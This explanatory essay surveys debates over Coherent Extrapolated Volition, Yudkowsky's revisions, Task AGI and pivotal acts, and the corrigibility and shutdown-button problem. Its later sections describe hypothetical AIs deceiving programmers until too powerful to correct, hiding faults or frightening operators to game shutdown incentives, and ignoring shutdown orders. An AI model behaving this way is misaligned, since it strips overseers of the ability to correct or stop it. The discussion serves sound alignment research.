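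The lesser punishment can be almost unimaginably bad, as long as the AI can think of something much worse. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ years.

Yudkowsky put the problem in simpler numbers. Suppose 1% of people want a hell for everyone else, which the others value at −100, while the best possible future is worth +1 to them. Even if every other dictator would give them that future, they can expect

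0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

A future in which the other 99% get nothing is worth 0 to them, so they would give up everything to avoid the lottery. The 1% could then use all the world's resources as they liked in return for not creating hell. If hell is worse than −100, the others would also accept some suffering. More generally, if a share f of people want a hell worth −H to the rest, the lottery is worth (1 − f) − fH to the rest, which is negative whenever H > (1 − f)/f.

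| Share who want a hell | Value of hell to the others | Value of the lottery to the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1 | 0.98 |
| 1% | −100 | −0.01 |
| 1% | −1,000 | −9.01 |
| 1 in a million | −100 | 0.9999 |
| 1 in a million | −10,000,000 | −9.00 |

In the comments on Cederborg's post, one reader guessed that no human would still want eternal torture after proper reflection. The reader also thought that real fanatics are rare and so would have little influence, and that minds designed for happiness might be capable of as much pleasure as pain. Evolution seems to have given us a much greater capacity for suffering than for happiness, but an AI could design minds differently.

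The table shows that the rarity of hostile people is enough to protect the result only if hell is not too bad. If the greatest suffering is no worse than the greatest happiness is good, as in the first row, even 1% of the population can extract very little. But delegates are supposed to represent what people want, and many people would refuse to risk an eternity in hell for any amount of happiness. An AI could redesign people's capacity for suffering, but it would presumably need to settle the negotiation first.

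Cederborg replied that this way of bargaining gives the most extra influence to whoever is most determined to hurt others, whatever group the AI extrapolates, so the flaw does not depend on religion or on a particular guess about human nature. Widening the group to include animals or digital minds could make the problem worse, because only a few of these extrapolated minds would need a lasting wish to hurt others.

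### Can better rules remove the threat?

Telling the delegates that the option with the most votes wins would take away the fanatics' threat. But as Cederborg points out, any solid majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else, which the random-dictator baseline was meant to prevent.

Cederborg proposes that the AI should instead ignore any wish about a person in the base unless the wish shows concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of the AI counting it. The fanatics' wish to punish Steve, an ordinary person with no special influence, would then not count, so their delegates could not threaten him with it.

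This would stop the fanatics in Cederborg's example, but it may be hard to tell which wishes are about Steve. If Jill wants to live in a town without loud music, and Steve plays the drums, her wish could be about her own life or about his. Some fanatics may also sincerely believe that punishment is good for a heretic's soul, so the AI would need its own idea of well-being to rule this out. The rule also covers only people in the base, so it would not by itself protect new minds that someone wanted to create and torment, who were the victims in the selfish bastards problem. Moret's wider base would protect them, so his proposal and Cederborg's might work better together.

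Cederborg generalizes from his example, arguing that any AI that does what a group wants is dangerous to the individuals in it, because each of them has practically no influence over which wishes about them the AI adopts. He applies this to every version of CEV and to an AI that obeys a majority vote. He develops the argument further in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025).

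The example does not establish a claim this strong. An AI that followed a majority vote would never give in to 1% of the population, although it might do terrible things if 51% wanted them. A group can also choose to give its members rights, as Yudkowsky told Rovner. But Cederborg is right that nothing guarantees it will, and Steve has good reason to want that guarantee before anyone switches the AI on.

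The contributor check would probably prevent the outcome that Cederborg describes. Unless most contributors were fanatics, they would reject a future full of torture, and the fallback would leave out people who would use unchecked power to torture others. Contributors could only vote yes or no, so a fanatic among them could not offer a milder hell in exchange for votes. But this protection depends on the AI extrapolating the contributors correctly, so it would be unwise to choose a bargaining rule that is likely to need it.

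### What did Yudkowsky concede?

In 2023 Yudkowsky added a signed note to Arbital saying that Cederborg was right about the random-dictator baseline and that this was more than enough reason not to use it. He also wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He thought humans of ordinary intelligence probably should not attempt CEV anyway, even with a long time to think about it.

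The concession covers one way of settling disagreements. Yudkowsky did not say that the AI should stop extrapolating everyone, nor did he accept that every AI serving a group has the same flaw. The 2004 essay did not use a random dictator. Under its coherence rules, the AI would not act on a wish for hell that 1% of people held and 99% strongly opposed, because that wish would not cohere. This would be a good defence if the initial dynamic kept those rules.

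He also doesn't say in his note what should replace the baseline. One option is for the AI to do nothing unless people reach a deal. The 1% could then no longer threaten anyone with hell. But if every person had to prefer the deal to having no AI, a single fanatic could block it by insisting that an AI that spares heretics is worse than none. With Yudkowsky's numbers, the others would then be barely better off, getting 0 instead of −0.01. The advantage is much greater if the possible hell is worse, because they still can't end up below 0.

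Cederborg considers it significant that nobody noticed the flaw in the Arbital version, which he dates to 2016, for about seven years. He thinks this version is no longer much of a danger, because nobody who knew about the flaw would choose it, but that other proposals may contain flaws that are harder to find. Yudkowsky's remark about his own intelligence suggests that he took this worry seriously too.

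### The same 1% under CAV and CBV

CAV involves no bargaining, so the 1% would have nobody to threaten. Whether they got anything would depend on how the AI averaged people's goals. Suppose it has to decide separately whether to create a hell in each of 100 equal regions. For every 100 people, 99 want none and one wants a hell in every region. If the AI minimises the sum of the distances, it creates none. If it minimises the sum of the squared distances, the totals are

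no hells: 99 × 0² + 1 × 100² = 10,000

one hell: 99 × 1² + 1 × 99² = 9,900

two hells: 99 × 2² + 1 × 98² = 10,000.

It therefore creates one hell. If the other 99 regions are as good as possible, and Yudkowsky's values scale with the number of regions, this world is worth 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01 to everyone else, the same as the lottery. A rule that made the most dissatisfied person as satisfied as possible would create 50 hells.

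CAV's preference for compact goals might prevent this, since "no hells" is simpler than "no hells except in region 37". But the designers would have to anticipate the problem and give compactness enough weight. CAV is also less likely than CEV to find that the 1% would change their minds on reflection, because it mostly uses their current goals.

Under CBV, people who failed to agree would have no blend, and nobody would become dictator. The fanatical 1% could still block agreement if everybody had to accept the result. If people were assigned at random to groups of five, about 5% of the groups (1 − 0.99⁵) would contain at least one fanatic, who could refuse to sign. Discussion might help with someone like Goertzel and Pitt's Bob Jones, who longs to kill Martians but also wants to be nonviolent, but it would not help with a person whose deepest wish is for others to suffer, because no acceptable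 blend could contain the essence of that view.

The looser version of CBV would let the other 99% go ahead without the fanatics, which is probably the best result any of these methods could give. But the organisers would still need a reason to ignore the fanatics that would not also justify ignoring the migrant workers on the island's fish farm.

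## Did Yudkowsky disown the proposal?

Yudkowsky had found fault with his own work before the 2023 note about random dictators. Many people believe that he gave up on CEV within days of writing about it in 2004. If he did, critics have spent two decades arguing with an idea he had already dropped.

The belief that Yudkowsky disowned CEV goes back to a passage in which he calls his 2004 essay "already obsolete". But people who say he disowned it could mean that the essay is out of date, that CEV is the wrong ideal, or that it is the wrong goal for the first powerful AI anyone builds. He could consider the essay out of date and still endorse the ideal, and he could endorse the ideal while thinking that the first powerful AI should have a different goal.

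### What was obsolete in 2004?

Yudkowsky begins the essay with a joke about how quickly he changes his mind. He dates his information to May 2004 and says it should not become "dreadfully obsolete" until late June, when he plans to have an unexpected insight. In an update, he adds that it actually took two days, but that the text "isn't too far from the mark".

Yudkowsky realized that he had conflated CEV as an initial dynamic with CEV as a Nice Place to Live. He writes, "This essay is already obsolete!" and complains that for three years everything he tried to write had fallen behind his thinking by the time he published it. He then works out what needs to change.

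Yudkowsky moved the rules on coherence and influence to the Nice Place to Live because he was happy for people to compromise over ordinary rules, but not over the rules for making rules. Suppose the programmers choose a poor method for weighing people's wishes, and 90% of extrapolated humanity would like to replace it. Under the original rules, strong opposition from the other 10% might force a compromise, such as a slightly better version of the same method.

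This correction gives extrapolated humanity more power over the programmers' work, so it is hard to read as a retreat from CEV. It does remove a protection that minorities might have counted on, but the AI would still extrapolate the wishes of all humankind.

Yudkowsky left both the mistake and the correction in the final version of the essay. He says he did this to emphasise that he was still working on these issues, and adds that for all he knew he might "scrap coherent extrapolated volition entirely in 2005".

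That remark is better evidence of a disavowal than the word "obsolete", because it is about the proposal and not just the essay. But he said only that he might change his mind. He was just as cautious elsewhere in the essay, where he did not intend to trust any design until he saw it work and admitted that some of the remaining problems might be impossible or ill-defined. He also wrote that he had not chosen CEV lightly. He evidently did not scrap it in 2005, since he defended it against Sobel's objections after Muehlhauser and crazy88 raised them in 2012.

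### From the essay to the idea

LessWrong's old wiki reduced the passage to two sentences. The first says that "Yudkowsky considered CEV obsolete almost immediately after its publication in 2004". The second mentions his distinction between an initial dynamic and a Nice Place to Live, and says that his essay essentially conflated the two.

The second sentence is accurate, but the first is misleading, because Yudkowsky had called the essay obsolete, whereas the editors applied the word to CEV itself. They also put the claim straight after the problem that human values may not converge, which could easily suggest that he gave up for that reason. He had already planned for that problem in the essay by having the AI keep options open where humanity's course was unpredictable. His correction was about how easily people could change the programmers' rules.

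By February 2025, the LessWrong page also included a quotation from Yudkowsky about wishes that don't converge. He explains that the word "coherent" is a rule that the AI should act on the parts of a person's extrapolated wishes that fit together, not a claim that all of them will. His answer to the problem thus appeared on the same page as the statement that he had considered CEV obsolete since 2004.

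The sentence was on the page for about ten years, with one short break. It was probably there by March 2016, because LessWrong's revision history shows only minor edits between then and 2020, such as repairing a dead link. In August 2020 an editor, Gyrodiot, cut most of the article, including this sentence. The following month another editor, Ruby, made a large addition that probably restored it.

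Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, edited the page on 17 April 2026, and the version from that date no longer contains either sentence about the essay. It still lists the possibility that human values will not converge as one of CEV's main problems.

By March 2026, the claim had spread to Wikipedia, whose article on CEV had a section called "Yudkowsky's later view" that cited only the LessWrong page. According to this section, Yudkowsky described the concept as outdated almost immediately after publishing it, and warned against conflating it with a practical strategy for AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). LessWrong's editors had mentioned no such warning. They had written that Yudkowsky himself conflated two uses of CEV, and someone turned this into a warning to others about a different confusion.

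In 2004 Yudkowsky was describing what he planned to build, so the new version is wrong about that year. It resembles something he said years later, that CEV is an ideal and not a plan for a first AI.

### The argument on LessWrong

In January 2026 the LessWrong writer Towards Keeperhood posted *Advanced Intro to AI Alignment 2. What Values May an AI Learn*, which includes a short account of CEV. Towards Keeperhood suggests extrapolating one person's wishes in several ways, keeping whatever the results have in common, and then looking for what different people's results have in common. The writer describes CEV as not yet crisply specified and thinks people often use the name as a placeholder for whatever indirect description of human values turns out to be right.

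One commenter praised the post but thought that anyone who mentioned CEV should also mention that its creator "almost immediately disavowed it". The commenter said nobody really defended CEV and preferred the idea of a "long reflection", which is similar in spirit but leaves humans with more power.

Another participant replied that Yudkowsky had definitely not disavowed CEV, and that many people would be happy to defend it. They saw it mainly as an obvious point of agreement about how to share the gains from AI fairly, and as a picture of what success with superintelligence would look like. They guessed that the first commenter had misunderstood Yudkowsky's advice not to aim for CEV with a first superintelligence. To support this, they quoted Yudkowsky calling CEV a "luxury" target and writing it off for a first try.

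The confusion arose partly because LessWrong has two pages on CEV with almost the same title. The first commenter had linked to the site's copy of the Arbital page, which defends CEV at length, but was remembering the old wiki page. Someone then found the sentence about obsolescence on the old page, but thought Yudkowsky's later writing should count for more than what he believed in 2004.

A participant who checked this against the essay could not see where the wiki's editors had got the idea that Yudkowsky had conflated anything, and quoted the paragraph in which he says that the purpose of an initial dynamic is "to ask what solution we want". The idea comes from about a page later in the same section, where he writes, "When I originally wrote this essay, I was conflating the two purposes." The wiki's editors were right about the confusion but misdescribed what followed from it.

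The first commenter apologised, accepted that "disavowed" was probably the wrong term, and admitted being wrong about how many people would defend CEV. They still thought CEV had a fundamental flaw, because extrapolating people in different directions, or idealising them in different ways, would give different answers. This is a serious objection, much like the one about the order in which Nadia hears two arguments, but it does not show that Yudkowsky doubted the ideal. The commenter also disliked the name and believed that Yudkowsky did too, which would be a much smaller matter than disowning the idea.

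Participants in this discussion could still quote the old sentence, so they were probably writing before Habryka's edit in April and may have prompted it. Habryka had another reason to look at the page, since he published a post about CEV the day after the edit.

In that post, *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026), Habryka argues that even a brutal ruler's extrapolated wishes would probably lead to a world full of flourishing people. Dictators do many cruel things to stay in power, such as crushing rivals and buying off cronies, and Putin would not need to do them if his position were secure and he could become wiser. Habryka is over 90% confident about Putin, and thinks this future would be far better than a universe with nothing of value in it. A commenter replies that many people enjoy dominating others for its own sake, and expects a world in which Putin controlled an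 AGI to be worse than extinction.

Habryka used the term more loosely than Yudkowsky did in 2004, since he was asking about one man's wishes rather than humanity's. Towards Keeperhood's remark about placeholders applies here. When people use "CEV" for the general idea of acting on improved wishes, a flaw in the 2004 essay's rules doesn't make the term obsolete. They can still disagree about whether improved wishes would be good ones, as Habryka and the commenter did.

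### What did Yudkowsky change his mind about?

The best evidence of Yudkowsky's later view is the Arbital page on CEV, which describes it as "the literally optimal or ideal or normative thing to do" with an autonomous superintelligence, but only if you trust your ability to align the superintelligence perfectly on a very complicated target. He would have no reason to recommend CEV even under that condition if he thought it was the wrong ideal.

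LessWrong's copy of the page credits "Eliezer Yudkowsky, et al.", so he may not have written every sentence, but the page opens by presenting CEV as his proposal. In 2023 he publicly criticised the page in a signed note about the random-dictator baseline. He did not withdraw the ideal then, and the sentence calling CEV ideal remained.

The same page advises against giving CEV to the first AI anyone builds. It suggests CEV as a goal that everyone in a project might accept for their second AI, after a first one that carries out limited tasks set by its operators.

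This is a change from 2004. In the essay he says that "the initial dynamic should implement the coherent extrapolated volition of humankind", and he hopes to start the finished superintelligence before anyone else builds a dangerous one. He describes a young AI that calls a programmer when it is unsure, but that is an early stage of the same machine, and he has no plan for a separate, more limited AI to come first. One participant in the LessWrong discussion guessed that the Arbital page dates from around 2016. If so, Yudkowsky changed his mind within about twelve years of the essay.

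People who say Yudkowsky turned against CEV are partly right, since he did stop recommending it as the first thing to build. But they have the wrong date and passage. His 2004 correction was about the rules for adding up wishes, and it left CEV as the goal of the first superintelligence.

Yudkowsky has said that the essay is out of date and that CEV is the wrong first goal. He came closest to calling the ideal wrong in his remark about perhaps scrapping it in 2005. In his 2023 note, he goes further than rejecting CEV as a first goal, and doubts that humans of ordinary intelligence should attempt it even after long deliberation. But he could doubt that people would carry it out safely and still think the ideal is right.

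Whether CEV is a good ideal matters even if nobody should attempt it with their first AI. A team choosing that AI's goal should choose something else whether CEV is the wrong ideal or merely too hard, but the difference matters much more for what they do afterwards. According to Arbital, CEV is meant to answer the question of what people can agree in advance to try next, once they are out of immediate danger. If Alice, who is funding the project, worries that the engineers will keep the world for themselves, they could promise her that their second AI will follow everyone's extrapolated wishes. That promise is worth making only if CEV is a good ideal, since carrying out a bad one would be a mistake however long they waited.

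## Why does Yudkowsky want a limited, correctable AI first?

Yudkowsky's main worry about starting with CEV is that the programmers might make a mistake and be unable to correct it. An AI following CEV would act on its own judgment for as long as it existed, and it might not let anyone interfere. He would rather begin with an AI that does one limited job for its operators and lets them stop it.

### What makes CEV a bad first goal

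On Arbital, Yudkowsky's first reason is that CEV is an open-ended mission. A surgical robot that removes an appendix finishes its work, and people can then examine the patient. An AI following CEV would never finish, and it would keep meeting situations that nobody foresaw, including some that its own earlier actions had created. If each important decision carried an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous misjudgment, the risk would be about 0.1% over ten decisions but about 63% over 10,000.

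He also calls CEV a weird goal because it is recursive: the procedure's results feed back into it. The 2004 definition asks the AI to extrapolate people as they would wish to be extrapolated, so the AI needs part of the answer before it can start. For example, if the AI slightly overestimates how much Fred wants to become calmer, it models a calmer Fred and asks him how to continue, and he recommends becoming calmer still. After several rounds, Fred may care about very little, even though every version of him approved of the next step.

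Another problem is that the terms in the definition depend on values. Fred would "know more" if he read a medical library, but also if he learned every unkind thing his friends had ever thought about him, which might devastate him. Somebody has to decide whether and when he should learn those things, and whether he has grown or been damaged as a result.

Yudkowsky doubts that programmers could write all this down. They might first have to build an AI that does what they know they mean, even when their words suggest something else, and then tell it to carry out CEV. He calls this behavior "Do What I Know I Mean". It is also too complicated to specify, so the AI would need a system for learning goals in order to learn it. CEV would then be built on the AI's ability to understand instructions, which would be built on the goal-learning system, at least until the AI rewrote itself.

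A fault at the bottom of this stack would affect everything above it. For example, if the AI had learned to produce whatever its trainers approved of, it might extrapolate a Fred whose wishes pleased the trainers, who would probably find the result convincing.

This last reason applies less strongly to a more limited AI. It would also have to understand its instructions, but it would need to understand much less about people, and a misunderstanding would have less time to do harm. Yudkowsky allows that CEV could be a good first target if it turned out to be much simpler than it looks and there were time for a great deal of safety work before AGI. If AGI is 20 years away or less, he thinks it wiser to start with a limited task.

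### Only one attempt

None of this would be decisive if people could try CEV, see what went wrong and try again. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects AGI to kill everyone, puts most of the danger in the "first critical try", the first time people run an AI capable enough to kill everyone if they have aligned it badly. He thought ordinary human science could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He also thought a textbook from a century in the future might let people build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

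Yudkowsky agrees that people can learn a lot by practising on weaker AIs, but some problems may appear only in stronger ones. An AI can't deceive its programmers about its goals until it understands the programmers well enough to know what they want to see. And an AI that would seize control if it could has no reason to try before it has a plan that would work. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence of how either AI will behave later.

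Having only one attempt is an especially serious problem for CEV because an AI following it would be a Sovereign, an AI that acts without needing human approval. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says you can make an AI safe either by making it so good that you would never want to stop it or by making sure you can stop it if it goes wrong. A Sovereign is the first kind. It would treat your order to shut down as information about what you want, and would obey only if the best version of you wanted it to. The post adds that nobody realistically expects to build such an AI on the first try, or even the thousandth.

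A perfect Sovereign would be right to ignore a foolish order, but one with a mistaken idea of your best self would ignore a sensible order for the same reason and just as confidently. Its operators could not tell from its refusal which kind they had built. The Last Judge in the 2004 essay would not help at this point, because the judge could stop the AI only before it acted.

### Two strawberries on a plate

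Yudkowsky's alternative is a Task AGI, which would carry out limited jobs people gave it. The usual example is to place on a particular plate two strawberries that are identical down to the cells but not the molecules. No two natural strawberries match this closely, so the AI would probably have to invent new biotechnology to make them. But it would need very little understanding of ethics. It would have to know what strawberries and plates are, what counts as a match, and that it must not hurt anyone along the way.

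Unlike a person, an AI might not see when this job is done. Suppose it gets a score of 1 if the strawberries are on the plate and 0 if they aren't, and always picks the plan with the highest expected score. The expected score is then the probability of success. Once the strawberries are on the plate, the AI can still raise this probability by checking them again, guarding the room, or locking up anyone who might eat them.

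Telling the AI to accept any plan with at least a 99% chance of success doesn't reliably limit the scope of the task. The AI would have no need to raise the odds any further, but the rule would still allow it to take over the city and protect the plate with an army, because that plan also has a better than 99% chance of success.

The designers could therefore also subtract a penalty for impact, meaning how much a plan changes the rest of the world. In the following invented example, the penalty is 0.001 for each unit of impact.

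| Plan | Chance of success | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the strawberries in one laboratory | 99% | 1 | 0.989 |
| Also guard the plate for a year | 99.9% | 50 | 0.949 |
| Also take over the city | 99.99% | 10,000 | −9.000 |

The penalty keeps the AI in the laboratory, when it would otherwise take over the city. This depends on the designers choosing a large enough penalty and a good measure of impact, which is harder. If the AI's new way of printing cells could save thousands of patients, a crude measure would count their survival as a side effect, and the AI might destroy its notes to prevent it.

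Corrigibility is meant to protect people when the designers get such details wrong. A corrigible AI lets its operators correct it, change its goals or shut it down. Under the simple scoring rule, an AI that people switch off halfway scores 0, so it has a reason to hide the switch or lie about its plans. A corrigible AI would do neither, so if the operators saw it burning its notes, they could stop it and fix the measure of impact. However, building a corrigible AI is itself a hard problem.

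In a 2022 online discussion, someone defending the strategy of Yudkowsky's institute, now called MIRI, admitted that this kind of alignment would be more fragile than a successful CEV. This is because a strawberry-making AI would be safe only if its operators kept choosing the right tasks and procedures, while an AI that shared all our values could be trusted with almost any job.

### A pivotal act first, and CEV later

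Making two strawberries would not protect anyone from another laboratory's AI. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky supposes that two years after the leading group can destroy the world with AGI, five other groups will be able to do it too. He argues that an AI can be as safe as a sponge and still be no help if it leaves those groups free to continue their work.

Yudkowsky wants the first AI to carry out a pivotal act, a single large action that stops other people from building an AGI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips used to train AI, though he does not advocate it. Tiny machines would have to hunt for the chips across a complicated world, which would make the task needlessly hard to align. He offers the example as a mild overestimate of how much power a pivotal act would take, and says that every real candidate he knows of is too far outside normal politics to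 discuss. The stand-in lets him avoid an argument about burning chips, but because he does not name the real candidates, nobody else can check whether they would be easier or safer.

Yudkowsky denies that a weak AI could do the job. If an act were so easy that a harmless AI could perform it, people could probably perform it already. The AI must therefore be able to do things its operators could not work out themselves, and such an AI could kill them. He compares it to a nuclear core that is safe only while its designers' precautions hold. A Task AGI is limited in what it tries to do, but it may be capable of far more.

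This makes it difficult to limit the AI's impact, because burning every GPU is itself an enormous, intended impact. The designers would have to exempt the intended change from the impact penalty without exempting everything the AI might do to bring it about. They also can't practise the task itself because, as Yudkowsky notes, people would notice a thousand failed attempts to burn all the GPUs.

If the pivotal act worked, people would have time to decide what to do next. MIRI's 2017 strategy distinguished an "acute risk period", when someone might destroy the world soon after learning to build AGI, from a later "stable period". The strategy's defender thought that CEV might need decades of experience with working AGIs and a much better understanding of how human brains represent morality. During the stable period, the operators could argue with the rest of the world about whether to attempt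 CEV and which version to use. They would not have to wait if developing CEV turned out to be easy.

A critic in the same discussion wanted to finish the theory of CEV and publish it before anyone built AGI, so that whoever built it first would know what to do. The critic hoped that AI would help to complete the theory. The defender might have supported this if AGI were at least 200 years away, but thought about 8 or 25 years much more likely. The defender also rejected the complaint that the pivotal act amounts to taking over the world, arguing that an AI that went straight to CEV would take just as much control and leave people less time to choose a direction.

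Whether to build a Task AGI first or go straight to CEV depends on how likely each step is to work. Suppose a first Task AGI has a 10% chance of success, and CEV then has a 60% chance after a long period of preparation. The chance that both succeed is 6%, so going straight to CEV is more likely to produce a good CEV only if the first attempt has more than a 6% chance. Yudkowsky thinks a first attempt at CEV is far less likely to succeed than a first attempt at a limited task. If the Task AGI succeeded but people never managed CEV, they might at least still be alive.

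Preparation would not make the later launch reversible, though. People would know much more by then, could run more tests, and could get help from other AIs, but a Sovereign with the wrong goal would be as hard to stop in the stable period as in the acute one.

Any agreement to try CEV next would also have to hold after the pivotal act. Arbital suggests setting up commitments or checks in advance to keep the operators working toward CEV. But by then the operators may control the only AGI in the world, and everyone else may have only their promise to rely on. Yudkowsky does not describe a commitment that would bind people with that much power.

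### Goertzel's AGI Nanny

Goertzel had considered a similar plan in the years between his two variants of CEV. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) wondered whether some form of AI guardian might be the best way to reach a Singularity that reflected human values. The following year, Goertzel and Pitt described it as an AGI with at least human intelligence and great powers to watch and police the world, but no inclination to reproduce or radically modify itself. It would allow most science and technology to continue but forcibly prevent the early creation of highly advanced AGI, molecular nanotechnology or radically enhanced human brains. It would give up control when people understood AGI and its ethics well enough.

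It appealed to Goertzel and Pitt partly because they did not expect governments to control AGI development. They argued that countries which banned AGI would fall behind countries which didn't, and that secret AI research would be harder to detect than a nuclear test. They also saw no clear line between AGI and the ordinary AI that businesses and armies already relied on. A failed ban might move the work to people who cared less about safety.

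The Nanny and the Task AGI are both meant to buy time, but the Nanny's job is much less limited. By Yudkowsky's standard, it looks like an autonomous, open-ended mission. Burning GPUs is one act, whereas the Nanny would govern for years and have to judge which research "seemed to be leading" to something dangerous. If a hospital developed a brain implant that restored memory, for example, the Nanny would have to decide whether this was medicine or the start of radical enhancement.

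*Nanny AI*, a short reference page on LessWrong, lists some safeguards in Goertzel's design. The Nanny would reinterpret its goals when people prompted it to, and it would hand over to another AI at a time fixed in advance. The fixed date stops it from ruling forever on the grounds that people aren't ready, but they might not be ready when the date came. The design also refers to humanity's extrapolated desires, so it may need some of the same technology as CEV. The Nanny would also prevent any technology that might hinder it, which could include the tools needed to switch it off.

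According to the same page, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a Nanny safe would mean solving most or all of the problems of Friendly AI. This objection is strong against a machine that polices the whole world, but weaker against one that does a single job and stops. Goertzel and Pitt asked how a Nanny could come to power ethically and what would happen if it behaved unpredictably. They were also unsure it would be easier to build than an AGI that rapidly improved itself, and imagined two teams racing to build one of each from copies of the same code.

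In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, a journal article replying to philosopher David Chalmers, Goertzel also considered a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever. Goertzel and Pitt's Nanny is supposed to be temporary, but it is hard to see how people could be sure beforehand which kind they were getting.

### Why even the strawberries may be too hard

By 2022 Yudkowsky no longer expected the limited plan to work either. *AGI Ruin* contrasts a CEV-style Sovereign, which would want exactly what our extrapolated selves want, with a corrigible AGI, which would not share all our values but would still let us correct it. He thought the Sovereign's goal was too strange and complicated to teach an AI on the first try. He considered the corrigible AGI less hopeless but still expected it to fail, because almost any goal gives a capable AI a reason to resist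 correction. He warned that people who switch between the two designs can miss that each has its own fatal problem.

He had also greatly lowered his standards. In the same list, he said he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This is far less than satisfying everyone's extrapolated wishes, which explains why he came to call CEV a luxury. In the comment where he called it that, he said he expected strawberry alignment to be too hard for the people now building AI, and that "we'll just die". Even if they managed it by some miracle, he did not think the same miracle would be enough for CEV.

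Yudkowsky still ranked the two goals in the same order, but the ranking had become less useful as advice. A plan with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success is far better than one with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, but if these are the only options, the obvious response is to look for a way to avoid trying either.

Progress in AI since then has made one of his original reasons less convincing. Language models often follow the intended meaning of a carelessly worded instruction, which is roughly what "Do What I Know I Mean" requires. Matthew Barnett argued that specifying what people want now looks easier than Yudkowsky had suggested. Yudkowsky replied, in comments LessWrong collects under *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, that he had always expected a superintelligence to understand people, and that the hard part was making it care about what it understood. He thought better understanding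 would help about as much as smooth ball bearings help someone building a perpetual motion machine.

Barnett's side replied that the models act on what people mean and do not merely predict it. This is a fair point about present systems, and it suggests that the lower layers of Yudkowsky's stack may be easier to build than he feared. It is less reassuring about an AI strong enough for a pivotal act, because the models might follow instructions for reasons that stop applying when they have more power. Yudkowsky counts language models as a small piece of good news, since human language might become central to an AI's thinking. But he considers the success of deep learning in general very bad news, because it produces systems that are so hard to understand.

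His later advice is to "back off and augment", which means stopping work on superintelligence and making people more intelligent before anyone tries again. He doesn't think either experiments on weak, safe systems or a clever theory will be enough. He guesses that if today's kind of alignment researchers had a hundred years, they would choose a plausible but wrong solution and kill everyone at the end. He sounded more hopeful about a hundred years of work in 2022, but there he was imagining unlimited retries. He doesn't think making researchers faster would be enough either, though he expects that uploading human minds to computers would make it possible to improve them as well as speed them up.

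Yudkowsky has said that the three most important projects are preventing superintelligence in the near and medium term, making adults more intelligent, and producing much more intelligent babies. Neither CEV nor a Task AGI is on the list. The title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reflects the first priority.

In 2004 Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out what people would think if they were smarter. He would now like some people to become smarter and do the thinking themselves. This avoids trusting a machine's model of smarter people, but someone still has to decide which changes to a mind are improvements. One commenter worried that greatly enhanced people might treat everyone else as badly as humans treat animals. Another thought that powerful AI could arrive in five to ten years, too soon for genetically enhanced children to make a difference.

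The plan therefore depends on a long halt, which governments would have to enforce. Goertzel and Pitt thought in 2012 that governments couldn't do this, and Yudkowsky used to argue against people who expected policy to solve the problem. He says he is still not very optimistic about policy, but "there is just nothing else left".

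## Is a limited, correctable AI a better first goal?

The case for starting with a Task AGI depends on people being able to build a powerful AI that accepts correction, and on whoever gives it orders not abusing it. Critics doubt both. Some also think a pivotal act would be dangerous even if the AI did exactly what its operators asked.

### The shutdown button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, set out the technical problem. Under its definition, a corrigible AI must let its programmers change it or turn it off, and must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair its safety measures when they break, or at least report the fault, and any AI it builds must be corrigible too. According to the paper, failing to produce such an AI would be reason enough to give up on a project.

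Most goals give an AI a reason to resist correction. Suppose an AI's goal is to make as many cars as possible, and it learns that its programmers meant it to make good cars. If they correct it, it will make fewer cars, which is worse by its current goal. Understanding what they meant doesn't help, because its goal is to make cars, not to do what they meant. It might even pretend to accept the correction until it was too powerful to correct.

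The paper studies the simplest kind of correction, a button that is supposed to turn the AI off. The AI takes one action, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the AI takes a second action. If they don't press it, the AI scores points for its ordinary goal. If they do, it scores points for shutting down, and the designers have to decide how many.

In this invented example, the AI can earn 10 points by making cars, and there is a 30% chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button. If they press it, the AI gets only the points for shutting down. The AI can give up 1 of its 10 points to hide a fault from the programmers, so that they never press the button. It can also give up 1 point to frighten them, which raises the chance that they press it to 90%.

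| Points for shutting down | Work normally | Hide the fault | Frighten the programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 13.0 | 9.0 | 18.9 |

If the AI gets no points for shutting down, it does best by hiding the fault. If it gets 20, it does best by frightening the programmers, and it might do real damage to make sure they were frightened enough. It behaves well only when shutting down is worth about as much as carrying on, and that balance is easily lost. For example, if the AI found a way to make cars worth 50 points, it would expect 38 points from working normally (0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10) and 49 from hiding the fault.

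### Why indifference is not enough

One response is to adjust the points continually so that the AI never cares whether anyone presses the button. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A very intelligent AI could take control of the explosives or the person, but it would have no reason to if it were indifferent to the outcome.

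Soares and colleagues work through a version of this idea. Let U_N be the AI's ordinary goal and U_S the goal of shutting down. If the programmers press the button after action a, the AI scores U_S plus a correction:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a].

E means the average score the AI expects. The first term adds the score the AI would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and the second subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. Its expected score for any action is then the same whether or not anyone presses the button. The paper proves that such an AI will shut down when told to, and that it will not give up any points just to make a button press more or less likely.

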